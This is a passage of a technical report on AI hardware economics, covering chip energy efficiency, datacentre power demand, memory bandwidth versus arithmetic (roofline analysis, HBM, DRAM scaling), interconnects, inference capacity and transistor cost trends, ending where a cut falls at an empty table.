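Estimates of the yearly improvement in energy efficiency are similar when the number format is held fixed. The Green500 and the adjusted MIT series both give 30% a year, the step from the A100 to the B200 gives 32%, and Epoch AI's FP32 study gives 26%. A forecaster who expects number formats to stop shrinking should use about 30%.

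### From the chip to the datacentre

A chip's rated power is its thermal design power (TDP), the heat its cooling has to remove at full load. Actual consumption can differ. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a textbook that puts TDP at about two-thirds of peak power draw. This doesn't affect growth rates as long as the ratio stays the same, but it does affect estimates of a building's consumption made by adding up chip ratings.

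Servers also contain CPUs, memory and network equipment, and the building needs cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the energy used by the whole datacentre divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 57 million GPU-hours on A100s. It estimates that the servers used 27.4 gigawatt-hours and that cooling and other infrastructure used another 5.4, assuming a PUE of 1.2. Dividing the total energy by the GPU-hours gives 575 watts per GPU, 44% more than the A100's own 400 watts.

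In Morand and colleagues' data, training runs achieved only about 27% of their hardware's peak speed. At that rate, an A100 performs 84 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.15 trillion FLOP/s per watt of datacentre power. Its datasheet figures work out to 0.78 trillion per watt, about five times as much.

Large machines tend to be less efficient than small ones. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that draws 15,800 kilowatts, achieves 63 billion FLOP/s per watt. This is 14% less than KAIROS, which has the same architecture but draws only 46 kilowatts.

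More efficient datacentre buildings can save only a little more energy. PUE can't fall below 1, so cutting it from 1.2 to 1 would save a sixth of the energy. Chips whose energy efficiency improves by 30% a year deliver the same saving in about eight months. The industry has already made a large saving by moving work to more efficient buildings. Morand and colleagues cite a finding that datacentre energy use rose by only about 5% between 2012 and 2018, despite exponential growth in computing, because work moved to large, efficient sites. They add that energy use no longer stays this flat.

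### Why total consumption keeps rising

Total power is computing capacity divided by efficiency, so it falls only if efficiency grows faster than capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is a factor of 2.5 a year. If efficiency improves by 30–40% a year, the power needed by each quarter's new chips grows by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9 a year. This figure is rough because a chip's measured capacity and efficiency both depend on the number format.

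Epoch AI estimates that the power capacity of all AI datacentres had reached tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to the peak electricity demand of New York State. Chip shipments support this estimate. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by then, which would draw 20 gigawatts before overhead if each used 1,000 watts, though many older chips use less.

Part of the increase comes from individual chips drawing more power. The rated power of Nvidia's best GPU rose 6.4-fold, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. The fitted trend of 8.6% a year would have produced only a 4.4-fold rise, because much of the increase came in the last few years. For a long time, the standard expansion slot limited power, because a card in it can receive at most about 300 watts. Of the 102 GPUs in the MIT dataset, 60 are rated between 200 and 300 watts. The newest GPUs need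 special power supplies and cabling. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that Nvidia's B300 draws two to three times as much power as the top server and workstation CPUs of its year, and that AMD's rival MI355X draws 27% more than the B300.

Much of the rest comes from buying more chips. Morand and colleagues estimated the energy used to train 234 AI models and found that it grew exponentially between 2012 and 2025, even though developers kept moving to more efficient hardware. They consider this consistent with a rebound effect, in which savings from efficiency encourage developers to train larger models. Their data don't show that efficiency caused the growth, since developers with rapidly growing budgets might have trained larger models anyway.

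Budgets translate into electricity through the number of watts per dollar of chips:

watts per dollar = (FLOP/s per dollar) / (FLOP/s per watt).

Epoch AI reports that computation per dollar and computation per watt have grown at roughly the same rate, so watts per dollar have stayed roughly constant and power grows in line with spending on chips. It estimates that computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or grows 32% a year. The claim fits its other figures only if efficiency doubles every 2.7 years. If efficiency grew 40% a year, watts per dollar would fall by about 6% a year.

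The MIT data suggest a steeper fall in watts per dollar. For the best Nvidia GPU of each year, launch prices rose 22.7% a year and rated power 8.6%, so watts per dollar fell 11% a year. Across all 102 GPUs, they fell 9% a year. Adjusting the prices for inflation would make both declines somewhat smaller. Launch prices also include Nvidia's profit margin, so a higher margin lowers watts per dollar without saving any electricity.

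Forecasts of power demand depend on whether watts per dollar stay flat or fall. Suppose annual spending on AI chips grows tenfold in five years. If watts per dollar stay flat, the chips bought in the fifth year need ten times as much power as those bought at the start. If watts per dollar fall by 11% a year, they still need more than five times as much.

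## Have memory and bandwidth kept up with arithmetic?

Memory and bandwidth have not kept up with arithmetic, at least on single chips. For each byte per second of memory bandwidth, Nvidia's best datacentre GPU of 2025 can do about 40 times as many operations per second as its best of 2010. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of that increase came with the first tensor cores in 2017, and for 16-bit numbers the ratio has not grown since 2022. Chipmakers partly get around slow memory by linking many chips so closely that each has to read only a small part of a model.

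### The roofline rule

A processor can calculate only with numbers that have arrived from memory. The arithmetic intensity of a program is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves between the processor and its off-chip memory. On a chip with a peak of P FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of W bytes per second, a program with intensity I achieves at most

min(P, W·I) FLOP/s.

Engineers call this rule the roofline because a graph of speed against intensity rises in a straight line, then flattens at the chip's peak speed. The line flattens at I = P/W. Below that intensity, memory bandwidth limits the speed and some of the arithmetic units are idle. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* applies the same analysis to the network between chips.

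Nvidia's H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so a program must do at least 989/3.35, or about 295, operations for each byte it moves to or from memory to reach that peak. A program that does 100 operations per byte can reach only 335 trillion FLOP/s, about a third of the peak.

The GB300 is the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in racks of 72. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists such a rack at 1,080,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP4 and 576 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Per chip, that is 15,000 trillion FLOP/s and 8 terabytes per second, so a program must perform 1,875 operations per byte to keep the chip busy. Comparing this figure with the H100's overstates how far bandwidth has fallen behind arithmetic, because a byte holds two 4-bit numbers but only half of a 16-bit one.

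### Why training and text generation differ

Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying inputs by large matrices of weights. Suppose a layer has n × n weights and processes a batch of B tokens (words or pieces of words) together. This takes 2Bn² operations. In FP16 the chip reads n² weights and Bn inputs and writes Bn outputs, at two bytes each, so the intensity is

I = 2Bn²/(2n² + 4Bn) = B/(1 + 2B/n).

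In training, the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. With n = 8,192 and a batch of 8,192 tokens, the intensity is about 2,700 operations per byte, nine times what the H100 needs.

A model generating text for a single user can't do this, because each new token depends on the one before. The batch is then one token, and the intensity is about 1 FLOP per byte. At that intensity, an H100 reaches at most 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, about 0.3% of its peak. A model with 30 billion weights occupies 60 gigabytes in FP16. Reading the weights takes 18 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds.

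Companies therefore serve many users at once, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. If the batch is small compared with n, memory and arithmetic take equally long when

B = (P/W) × (bytes per weight)/2.

This break-even batch is 295 tokens for the H100, in both FP16 and FP8, and 469 for the GB300 in FP4. It is a fairer measure of the imbalance than operations per byte because it accounts for lower-precision numbers taking up fewer bytes.

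Larger batches let users share each read of the model's weights, but the chip still has to read a separate KV cache ("keys and values") for each user. This cache holds intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation, which a language model refers back to when it chooses the next token.

Epoch AI calculated both durations for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. The table gives them in milliseconds for B users who each send an 8,000-token prompt and receive a 1,000-token answer.

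| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Writing the answers | 0.3 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

Arithmetic and data movement can overlap, so each stage takes roughly as long as the slower of the two. With 100 users, reading the prompts takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and about one millisecond of data movement, so arithmetic is the limit. Writing is limited by data movement however many users there are, because moving the caches alone takes 0.5 milliseconds per user, which is longer than the arithmetic takes.

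Operators have two ways to use the idle arithmetic units. They can process new prompts while the chip writes other users' answers. Epoch AI estimates that arithmetic then becomes the limit for the whole rack at about 870 users. (That estimate puts the arithmetic for writing at 0.5 × B; with the 0.3 in the table, the limit is about 1,090.) They can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in a single pass. This makes writing about three times as fast and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

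In practice, memory is a tighter constraint than one would expect from datasheets. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5, it found that Nvidia's GPUs achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic but only 30% of their peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure is also lowered by the time chips spend communicating with one another, so memory explains only part of the shortfall.

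### How far the ratio has moved

Published growth rates consistently show that memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. The first two rows come from Del Sozzo and colleagues, and the third comes from Epoch AI's 2023 study.

| Sample | Memory size doubles every | Bandwidth doubles every | Arithmetic doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Nvidia datacentre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 3.29 years | 3.41 years | 1.43 years (FP16) |
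| Best Nvidia GPU of each year, 2007–2025 | 2.66 years | 2.68 years | 1.32 years (FP16) |
| Epoch AI's sample, 2010–2023 | about 4 years | about 4.1 years | 2.3 years (FP32) |

For the best GPU of each year, FP16 operations per byte of bandwidth grew 30.2% a year. At that rate the ratio rises 52-fold in fifteen years. Epoch AI's doubling times give a much smaller increase over the same span:

2^(15/2.3 − 15/4.1) ≈ 7.

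The estimates differ so much mainly because only the MIT series includes tensor cores. The table lists individual chips to show when the ratio changed, using Nvidia's peak rates without sparsity.

| GPU | Format | Trillion FLOP/s | Terabytes per second | Operations per byte | Break-even batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2050, 2010 | FP32 | 1.03 | 0.144 | 7 | 14 |
| P100, 2016 | FP16 | 19 | 0.73 | 26 | 26 |
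| V100, 2017 | FP16 | 125 | 0.90 | 139 | 139 |
| A100, 2020 | FP16 | 312 | 2.04 | 153 | 153 |
| H100, 2022 | FP16 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 295 |
| B300, 2025 | FP16 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 | 281 |
| GB300, 2025 | FP4 | 15,000 | 8.0 | 1,875 | 469 |

From the C2050 to the B300, operations per byte rose 39-fold and the break-even batch 20-fold. Operations per byte rose more than fivefold in the single year between the P100 and the V100, when Nvidia added tensor cores. Over the following eight years the ratio only doubled, which is 9% a year. Removing the one-time jump from the MIT trend, as for peak speed and efficiency, gives almost the same rate, 8.5% a year (ln 1.302 − 0.182 = 0.082).

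A forecaster who extends the 30% trend would therefore expect memory to fall behind much faster than it has since 2017. In FP4, however, the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth is still rising. The GB300's break-even batch is 1.6 times the H100's because Nvidia gave the newer chip more 4-bit arithmetic without a matching increase in bandwidth.

Part of the "memory wall" reflects what Nvidia chose to build, rather than a failure of memory technology. The gap between arithmetic and memory is widest where designers used the most silicon for arithmetic. In 64-bit arithmetic, operations per byte grew only 7.3% a year among the best GPUs, and among GPUs with few 64-bit units, the ratio did not grow at all.

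Memory size and bandwidth have grown at nearly the same rate as each other, so the time a GPU needs to read its entire memory has hardly changed. It was 21 milliseconds for the C2050, which had 3 gigabytes, and is 36 milliseconds for a GB300. If a GB300's memory is full of weights and caches that it must read for every token, it can therefore make at most 28 passes a second, however fast its arithmetic is.

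### Why DRAM is hard to shrink

Designers could avoid most of this traffic by keeping the model in SRAM on the processor, but SRAM takes too much area and its cells have stopped shrinking, so most of the model has to stay in DRAM. A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, which a single transistor connects to a bitline. The cell is far smaller than a six-transistor SRAM cell, but its charge leaks, so the chip has to rewrite every bit more than ten times a second.

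To read a cell, the chip sets the bitline to half the supply voltage V and then opens the transistor. The charge spreads between the capacitor, with capacitance C, and the much longer bitline, with capacitance C_b. This moves the voltage on the bitline by

ΔV = (V/2) × C/(C + C_b).

With illustrative values of 1.1 volts for V, 10 femtofarads for C and 40 femtofarads for C_b, the shift is 0.11 volts. If C falls by half, the shift falls to 0.06 volts, which is harder for the amplifier at the end of the bitline to distinguish from noise. A smaller charge also leaks below the readable level sooner. Engineers therefore have to keep C nearly constant as they shrink the cell.

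They have done this by making the capacitor taller. It is a narrow upright cylinder, and its capacitance is proportional to the area of its wall, which is π times diameter times height. If its footprint halves, its diameter falls by a factor of 1.41, so its height has to rise by the same factor to preserve the wall area. The ratio of height to width therefore doubles each time the footprint halves. Capacitors are already dozens of times taller than they are wide, and taller ones are difficult to etch and tend to lean against their neighbours. A thinner insulating layer would also increase capacitance, but it would leak more charge.

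In the 1980s and 1990s, the capacity of a DRAM chip quadrupled about every three years, a roughly 100-fold increase per decade. Part of that increase came from making the chips larger. Density now only roughly doubles each decade, which is about 7% a year.

Memory in GPUs has grown much faster than DRAM density. Nvidia's best GPU had 80 gigabytes in 2020 and 270 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase. Density growth of 7% a year accounts for a factor of 1.4 over those five years. The remaining factor of 2.4 has to come from more DRAM silicon per GPU, which is one reason AI companies now face a shortage of memory.

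### What stacking adds

High-bandwidth memory gets its speed from the number of its connections. A manufacturer stacks several DRAM dies, joins them with vertical wires through the silicon and places the stack next to the processor on a base with very fine wiring. A stack of the kind in today's GPUs has 1,024 data wires, while a conventional graphics memory chip (GDDR) has 32. Bandwidth is the number of wires times the bits per second on each, divided by eight to give bytes. The H100 uses five stacks at about 5.2 gigabits per second per wire:

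5 × 1,024 × 5.2/8 ≈ 3,300 gigabytes per second.

The B300 has eight memory stacks, and each wire carries about 7.8 gigabits per second. Its bandwidth is 2.4 times the H100's because it has 1.6 times as many stacks and its wires are 1.5 times as fast.

Nvidia adopted HBM in its datacentre GPUs with the P100 of 2016. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that one version of the P100 moved 732 gigabytes per second, while the fastest memory of the previous generation moved 333. At first HBM offered less capacity, 16 gigabytes compared with up to 32 in older designs. Since then its bandwidth has grown 26.8% a year and its capacity 31.8%, both about 14 percentage points faster than GDDR's.

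Adding more memory stacks gets harder because each needs a place along the edge of the processor. Doubling the length and width of a die quadruples the area available for arithmetic but only doubles the edge. Blackwell's second die helped by adding edge as well as area. A taller stack holds more data but does not move it faster unless it also has more or faster wires.

HBM4, which the standards body JEDEC published in 2025, doubles the number of wires per stack to 2,048. At the standard's 8 gigabits per second per wire, a stack moves about 2 terabytes per second, twice as much as a stack on the B300. The standard also allows 16 dies of 4 gigabytes each, or 64 gigabytes per stack.

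Even so, arithmetic may grow faster than memory bandwidth. Nvidia claims that its next platform, Vera Rubin, will reach 50,000 trillion FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, 3.3 times the GB300's figure. Eight HBM4 stacks at the standard speed would only double the GB300's bandwidth. To preserve the GB300's ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic, each stack would need to deliver about 3.3 terabytes per second, or 13 gigabits per second on every wire. Manufacturers can exceed the standard speed, but they would have to do so by more than 60%.

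3D DRAM puts many layers of memory cells within one die, as modern flash memory does, and many layers go through the same manufacturing steps together. HBM instead stacks finished dies, and the manufacturer pays to process each one. In 3D DRAM the cells lie on their sides, so the capacitor can extend sideways, and density would depend on the number of layers instead of the capacitor's footprint. Manufacturers are still developing it. A nearer step is to stand each cell's transistor upright, which would cut the cell's area by a third and give a one-time 50% increase in density. Both changes would mainly increase memory capacity and perhaps make memory cheaper. Neither adds wires between the memory and the processor, so neither would do much for bandwidth by itself.

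### Links between chips

Large models don't fit on one chip, and training them in a reasonable time takes thousands, so the speed of the connections between chips also matters. Nvidia's NVLink and Google's Inter-Chip Interconnect (ICI) are proprietary connections that are much faster than standard ones. In a GB300 rack, NVLink switches let any of the 72 GPUs exchange data with any other. Google's ICI connects each TPU directly to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid of up to 9,216 chips in an Ironwood system.

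NVLink bandwidth has grown about as fast as memory bandwidth. Nvidia rated it at 160 gigabytes per second for the P100 in 2016 and 1,800 for the B300 in 2025, counting both directions. That is an 11-fold increase in nine years, or a doubling every 2.6 years. Peak FP16 throughput grew almost 120-fold over the same period.

A version of the roofline rule shows why training needs these links. In the simplest arrangement, every chip has a complete copy of a model with N weights and trains on its own b tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, so each chip does 6Nb operations in a step. The chips then average their corrections to the weights, for which each has to send about 4N bytes if the corrections are 16-bit numbers. The intensity is

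6Nb/4N = 1.5b operations per byte sent.

The number of tokens each chip must process per step to stay busy does not depend on the size of the model. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second over NVLink and do about 2,200 operations in the time it takes to send one byte, so it needs roughly 1,500 tokens per step. Over an ordinary cluster network at 50 gigabytes per second, it needs about 13,200. For 10,000 chips, that adds up to 132 million tokens per step, while developers of large published models have used tens of millions at most.

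NVLink solves this by letting a group of chips share one copy of the model. If eight chips share a copy, each holds an eighth of the weights and sends an eighth of the corrections over the slow network. The group as a whole then needs 13,200 tokens, and 10,000 chips need about 16 million. But the eight chips have to exchange intermediate results in every layer, and only very fast links can carry that traffic without holding up the arithmetic.

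Links also help when a company runs a finished model. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a B200 served the model DeepSeek R1 at 941 tokens per second in a server of eight GPUs and at 4,130 in a rack of 72. Wing VC is a venture capital firm and reports the test second-hand, but the direction makes sense because spreading the model over 72 chips instead of eight leaves each chip with a ninth as many weights to hold and read, which frees memory and bandwidth for users' caches.

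### The Inference Performance Index

Total capacity for inference, which means running a finished model, has recently grown faster than arithmetic. Li of Epoch AI, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's AI chips could serve 4.6 times as much agentic work in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. The chips' peak 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Agentic work means long tasks in which a model calls tools and reads the results. The estimate applies Epoch's new Inference Performance Index to its data on chip sales. The index, described in Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by memory and communication as well as FLOP/s.

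*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article in the Russian technology press, explains that the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on memory size, bandwidth, links between chips and support for low-precision number formats. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that the total capacity of AI chips grew between 4.2- and 5.1-fold in a year, given the uncertainty about which chips companies bought.

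Agents reread a lot of text. Over 85% of the tokens that agents used through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, came from cached prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. A cached prompt needs little new arithmetic, but its cache still takes up memory, and the chip rereads that cache for each new token. SemiAnalysis reports that long conversations strain HBM capacity so much that operators move caches to slower memory and back, and between chips.

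By this measure, one GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. No single specification improved that much. The GB300's 8-bit arithmetic is about 2.3 times as fast, its bandwidth 1.7 times as high and its memory twice as large. Much of the difference comes from the links between GPUs, which let them share one copy of the weights. At the cache size Epoch AI gives for Kimi K2.6, a context of 262,000 tokens takes up 9.2 gigabytes. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, of which the weights take up 500, leaving room for 68 requests, or 8.5 per GPU. A GB300 rack also holds one copy of the weights but has 20,700 gigabytes, enough for about 2,200 requests, or 30 per GPU. Memory size and sharing alone therefore give a 3.6-fold gain. The rest presumably comes from 4-bit arithmetic, faster links and the particular model that the index assumes.

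The finding is weak evidence against a memory wall. Agentic capacity grew faster than arithmetic because memory was the limit and Blackwell chips eased that limit. If arithmetic had been the limit, agentic capacity could not have grown much faster than arithmetic did. In mid-2026, Blackwell chips provided half of the world's 8-bit arithmetic but 73% of its agentic capacity, so each unit of their arithmetic supported 2.7 times as much agentic work as a unit on other chips.

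The finding is better evidence against the claim that the gap keeps widening everywhere. Epoch AI's earlier estimates also count against that claim, with total memory bandwidth across all AI chips in use growing 4.1-fold a year and total arithmetic 3.4-fold. Those totals reflect both better chips and larger purchases, so bandwidth per operation can rise across all chips in use even while it stays flat from one new GPU to the next. The H200, for example, has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 and 43% more bandwidth.

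The 4.6-fold figure depends partly on the assumed workload, which has a long context of 262,000 tokens. Coding tasks in AgentPerf, an independent benchmark, average about 27,000 tokens and reach at most 131,000. Shorter contexts need less memory per request, so capacity for them has probably grown at a rate closer to that of arithmetic. Nvidia claims that the GB300 runs up to 20 times as many AgentPerf agents per megawatt as the H200, but this is a manufacturer's best case for one model at one required speed.

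The index also measures potential output rather than achieved output. When Epoch AI tested it with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half the calculated throughput. If every chip falls short by the same proportion, the growth rate doesn't change. In the worst case, only Blackwell falls short, and its 73% share of the total counts for half as much. Growth would still be at least 4.6 × (0.73/2 + 0.27), or 2.9-fold, slightly more than the growth in arithmetic.

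Epoch AI expects slower growth. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The move from eight linked GPUs to 72 was also an unusually large step. According to the same Russian article, Vera Rubin has only 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300 per GPU on the index. Vera Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic is supposed to be 3.3 times as fast, so the gap would start to widen again with the next generation.

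## Is computing still getting cheaper?

AI chips deliver more computing per dollar every year, but transistors have hardly become cheaper since 2020. By the best published estimates, the cost of a transistor more than halved between the 16 nm and 5 nm processes, then fell by only 4% at 3 nm. Buyers of AI chips still got about 49% more performance per dollar each year between 2023 and 2025. Most of that growth came in one jump, when they switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

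### What a transistor costs

Nvidia pays TSMC by the wafer, so the cost of a transistor depends on how many working ones a wafer holds:

cost per transistor = wafer price / (good dies per wafer × transistors per die).

Epoch AI estimates that a wafer for Nvidia's B200 costs $17,000 and that about 60% of the dies work. If 60 dies fit on the wafer, 36 work. Each has 104 billion transistors, so a billion transistors cost $17,000/(36 × 104), or about $4.50.

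*Defying Moore* estimates the price of a wafer and the area and cost of a transistor for five processes, relative to 12 nm. The third row of the table is calculated from the first two.

| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Area per transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Price times area | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
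| Transistor cost | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

From 16 nm to 3 nm, wafers became 2.62 times as expensive, but the cost of a transistor fell to 43% of its 16 nm level, or 50% of its 12 nm level.

The last two rows should match if yields stay the same, but at 3 nm they are 0.37 and 0.50, probably because the area row describes only logic, while real chips also contain SRAM, which has stopped shrinking. At the wafer prices in the table, the silicon for WikiChip Fuse's example chip, which includes SRAM, would cost 0.46 times as much at 5 nm as at 16 nm, and 0.45 times as much at 3 nm. The cost row gives almost the same ratios, 0.45 and 0.43.

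Transistor cost fell about 15% a year between the start of TSMC's 16 nm production in 2015 and its 5 nm production in 2020. It then fell less than 2% a year until 3 nm production began at the end of 2022. *Measuring Moore's Law*, an economic study of chip manufacturing, puts the historical average decline at 20 to 30% a year.

### When did the decline end?

Some engineers think transistors stopped getting cheaper much earlier. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops 3D chips, argued in 2014 that the cost had stopped falling at 28 nm. He writes in Semiconductor Digest that Milind Shah of Google confirmed this at a 2023 conference, where Shah said that each generation used to cut the cost by 30% but that it had stayed flat since 28 nm. *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, published by Tom's Hardware, adds that by Shah's figures the cost of 100 million gates had risen since 2012.

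This contradicts *Defying Moore*, in which cost falls 47% between 16 nm and 7 nm alone. Part of the disagreement may come from inflation. If Shah did not adjust for it, a flat cost over eleven years of 2.5% inflation is a 24% fall in real terms. The result also depends on whether an analyst uses TSMC's early list price or the price large customers pay later, on the yield they assume, and on how much of the chip is SRAM. The academic estimates deserve more weight because a reader can check them against chip areas from another source, and because Or-Bach sells an alternative to shrinking transistors.

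Hutcheson also relies on inflation to argue that costs must now rise. At 4% a year, prices rise 8.2% in two years. If density grows only 7% in that time, a transistor costs 1.1% more (1.082/1.07 = 1.011), but 6.5% less in real terms. Hutcheson's stronger point is that new processes are more complex, which raises costs faster than general inflation.

He recalls that Moore expected the law to fail if the cost of silicon area rose by more than 30%. *Defying Moore* gives wafer price increases of 25% from 7 nm to 5 nm and 24% from 5 nm to 3 nm, both within Moore's limit. The decline in cost stalled mainly because density grew too slowly.

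At 2 nm, wafer prices may exceed the limit too. Bajarin (2026) claims in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 to make at N5 and will cost about $11 at A16. He works for Creative Strategies, a consultancy that sells the full analysis, and his cost model is proprietary. His N5 figure is plausible, since it is close to the $4.50 calculated above for the B200. His A16 figure depends on wafer prices that TSMC does not publish.

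Press reports of those prices vary widely. In *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, Sims cites a Taiwanese newspaper that reports a 66% rise over 3 nm. PhoneArena's *TSMC officially enters the 2nm chipset realm* also gives $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer, but $20,000 for a 3 nm one. Another PhoneArena article reports only $22,000–24,000 for 2 nm. The last column assumes unchanged yield and the 15% gain in density that TSMC claims for a mixed design.

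| Source | Price of a 2 nm wafer | Rise over 3 nm | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims | $30,000 | 66% | +44% |
| PhoneArena | $30,000 | 50% | +30% |
| PhoneArena, lower report | $22,000–24,000 | 10–20% | −4% to +4% |

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* reports a rumoured price of $45,000 per A16 wafer, 2.6 times the B200's wafer price. If a whole A16 chip is 1.46 times as dense as one at N5, the earlier estimate for N2, Bajarin's $5.40 becomes about $9.80. His forecast is therefore roughly what the rumour implies, and would be wrong if the rumour is wrong.

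The evidence indicates that costs fell steeply until 5 nm and hardly fell at 3 nm. They are likely to rise at 2 nm if wafers really cost $30,000, but no academic estimate covers that process yet.

### Factories and TSMC's prices

Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Bajarin estimates that a factory producing 50,000 wafers a month cost $16 billion at N5 and costs $28–30 billion at N2 and A16. N2 production began about five and a half years after N5 production, so the cost grew at a rate that would double it every six to seven years, which is slower than Rock's law predicts.

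A factory that runs at full capacity for five years produces three million wafers, so its cost comes to about $5,300 per wafer at N5 and $9,300–10,000 at N2. The increase of $4,000–4,700 accounts for about a third of the rise in wafer price from $17,000 to the rumoured $30,000. Running costs and TSMC's profit would have to account for the rest. Chipmakers used to keep 60–70% of their equipment when they moved to a new process, but according to Bajarin they can reuse much less of it at the newest nodes.

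TSMC can also raise prices on processes that have not changed. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*, reports that the increase will cover older nodes as well. The company denies being opportunistic. For a customer with a finished design, a 10% higher wafer price makes every transistor 10% more expensive, regardless of TSMC's production costs.

### Estimates of computing per dollar

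AI Impacts' *Recent Trend in the Cost of Computing* (2017), from a group that researches the future of AI, found that price-performance was growing more slowly than before. The cheapest GPUs were taking 10 to 16 years to deliver ten times as much FP32 performance per dollar, compared with about four years over the previous quarter-century. The group saw no further slowdown between 2011 and 2017. It took many prices and speeds from Wikipedia and warned of remaining errors. Its summary, AI Impacts' *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, said only that progress "tentatively looks slower than usual".

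The Cambridge economists Coyle and Hampton (2023) date the slowdown later. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, they included new types of chip and cloud computing, and found that costs fell rapidly until the mid-2010s and more slowly after that.

In 2022 Epoch AI used a larger sample of GPUs and found faster growth than AI Impacts had found. One of the researchers later warned that FP32 was the wrong measure for modern machine learning, because it leaves out tensor cores and shorter number formats. The 2026 estimate in the last row includes both.

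| Estimate | Sample and period | Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Cheapest GPUs, 8–10 years to 2017 | FP32 | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs common in machine learning research | FP32 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | Operations × bits | 49% | 1.7 years |

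### A jump in 2024 and 2025

For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI added up the performance of all the chips sold in a quarter and divided it by what buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold).

Performance per dollar grew 49% a year in constant 2025 dollars, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. Without the inflation adjustment, growth was 45%. The estimate covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon, and it gives popular chips more weight than rare ones.

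Performance per dollar grew unevenly. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as Blackwell took over. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, it grew 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. The fitted rate of 49% is higher because a straight line fits this curve poorly.

Epoch AI's quarterly data also suggest that the jump was ending. Blackwell chips made up 79% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, and performance per dollar was only about 2% higher than in the previous quarter. Once nearly all spending goes to one generation of chips, average performance per dollar can rise only if those chips get cheaper or buyers switch to better ones.

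Epoch AI measures performance as peak operations per second times the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers with half as many bits gets the same score, so most of the gain from shorter formats cancels out. Without this correction, progress looks much faster. The seventeenfold gain in computation per dollar between Nvidia's flagships of 2016 and 2022 appears to be calculated from 16-bit operations on the older chip and 8-bit operations on the newer one. Multiplying by the number of bits reduces the gain to a little under ninefold.

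The correction fails when a chip is disproportionately fast in its shortest format. The GB300 reaches 15,000 trillion operations per second in FP4, which multiplied by 4 bits gives a score of 60,000 trillion. The B300, essentially the same GPU, reaches 2,250 trillion in FP16, which multiplied by 16 bits gives 36,000 trillion. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, which matches the FP4 score. Using the FP16 score, the ratio would be about 1.4.

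The GB300 accounted for over half of spending in late 2025, so replacing its FP4 score with the FP16 one reduces overall growth from 40% to about 28% a year. A company that trains in 16-bit numbers can therefore expect computing to get cheaper at a rate closer to 30% a year than 49%.

### Cheaper computing from equally expensive transistors

Performance per dollar is the product of two ratios:

FLOP/s per dollar = (FLOP/s per transistor) × (transistors per dollar).

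The table applies this to three Nvidia GPUs, using FP16 without sparsity and Epoch AI's estimates of early selling prices.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
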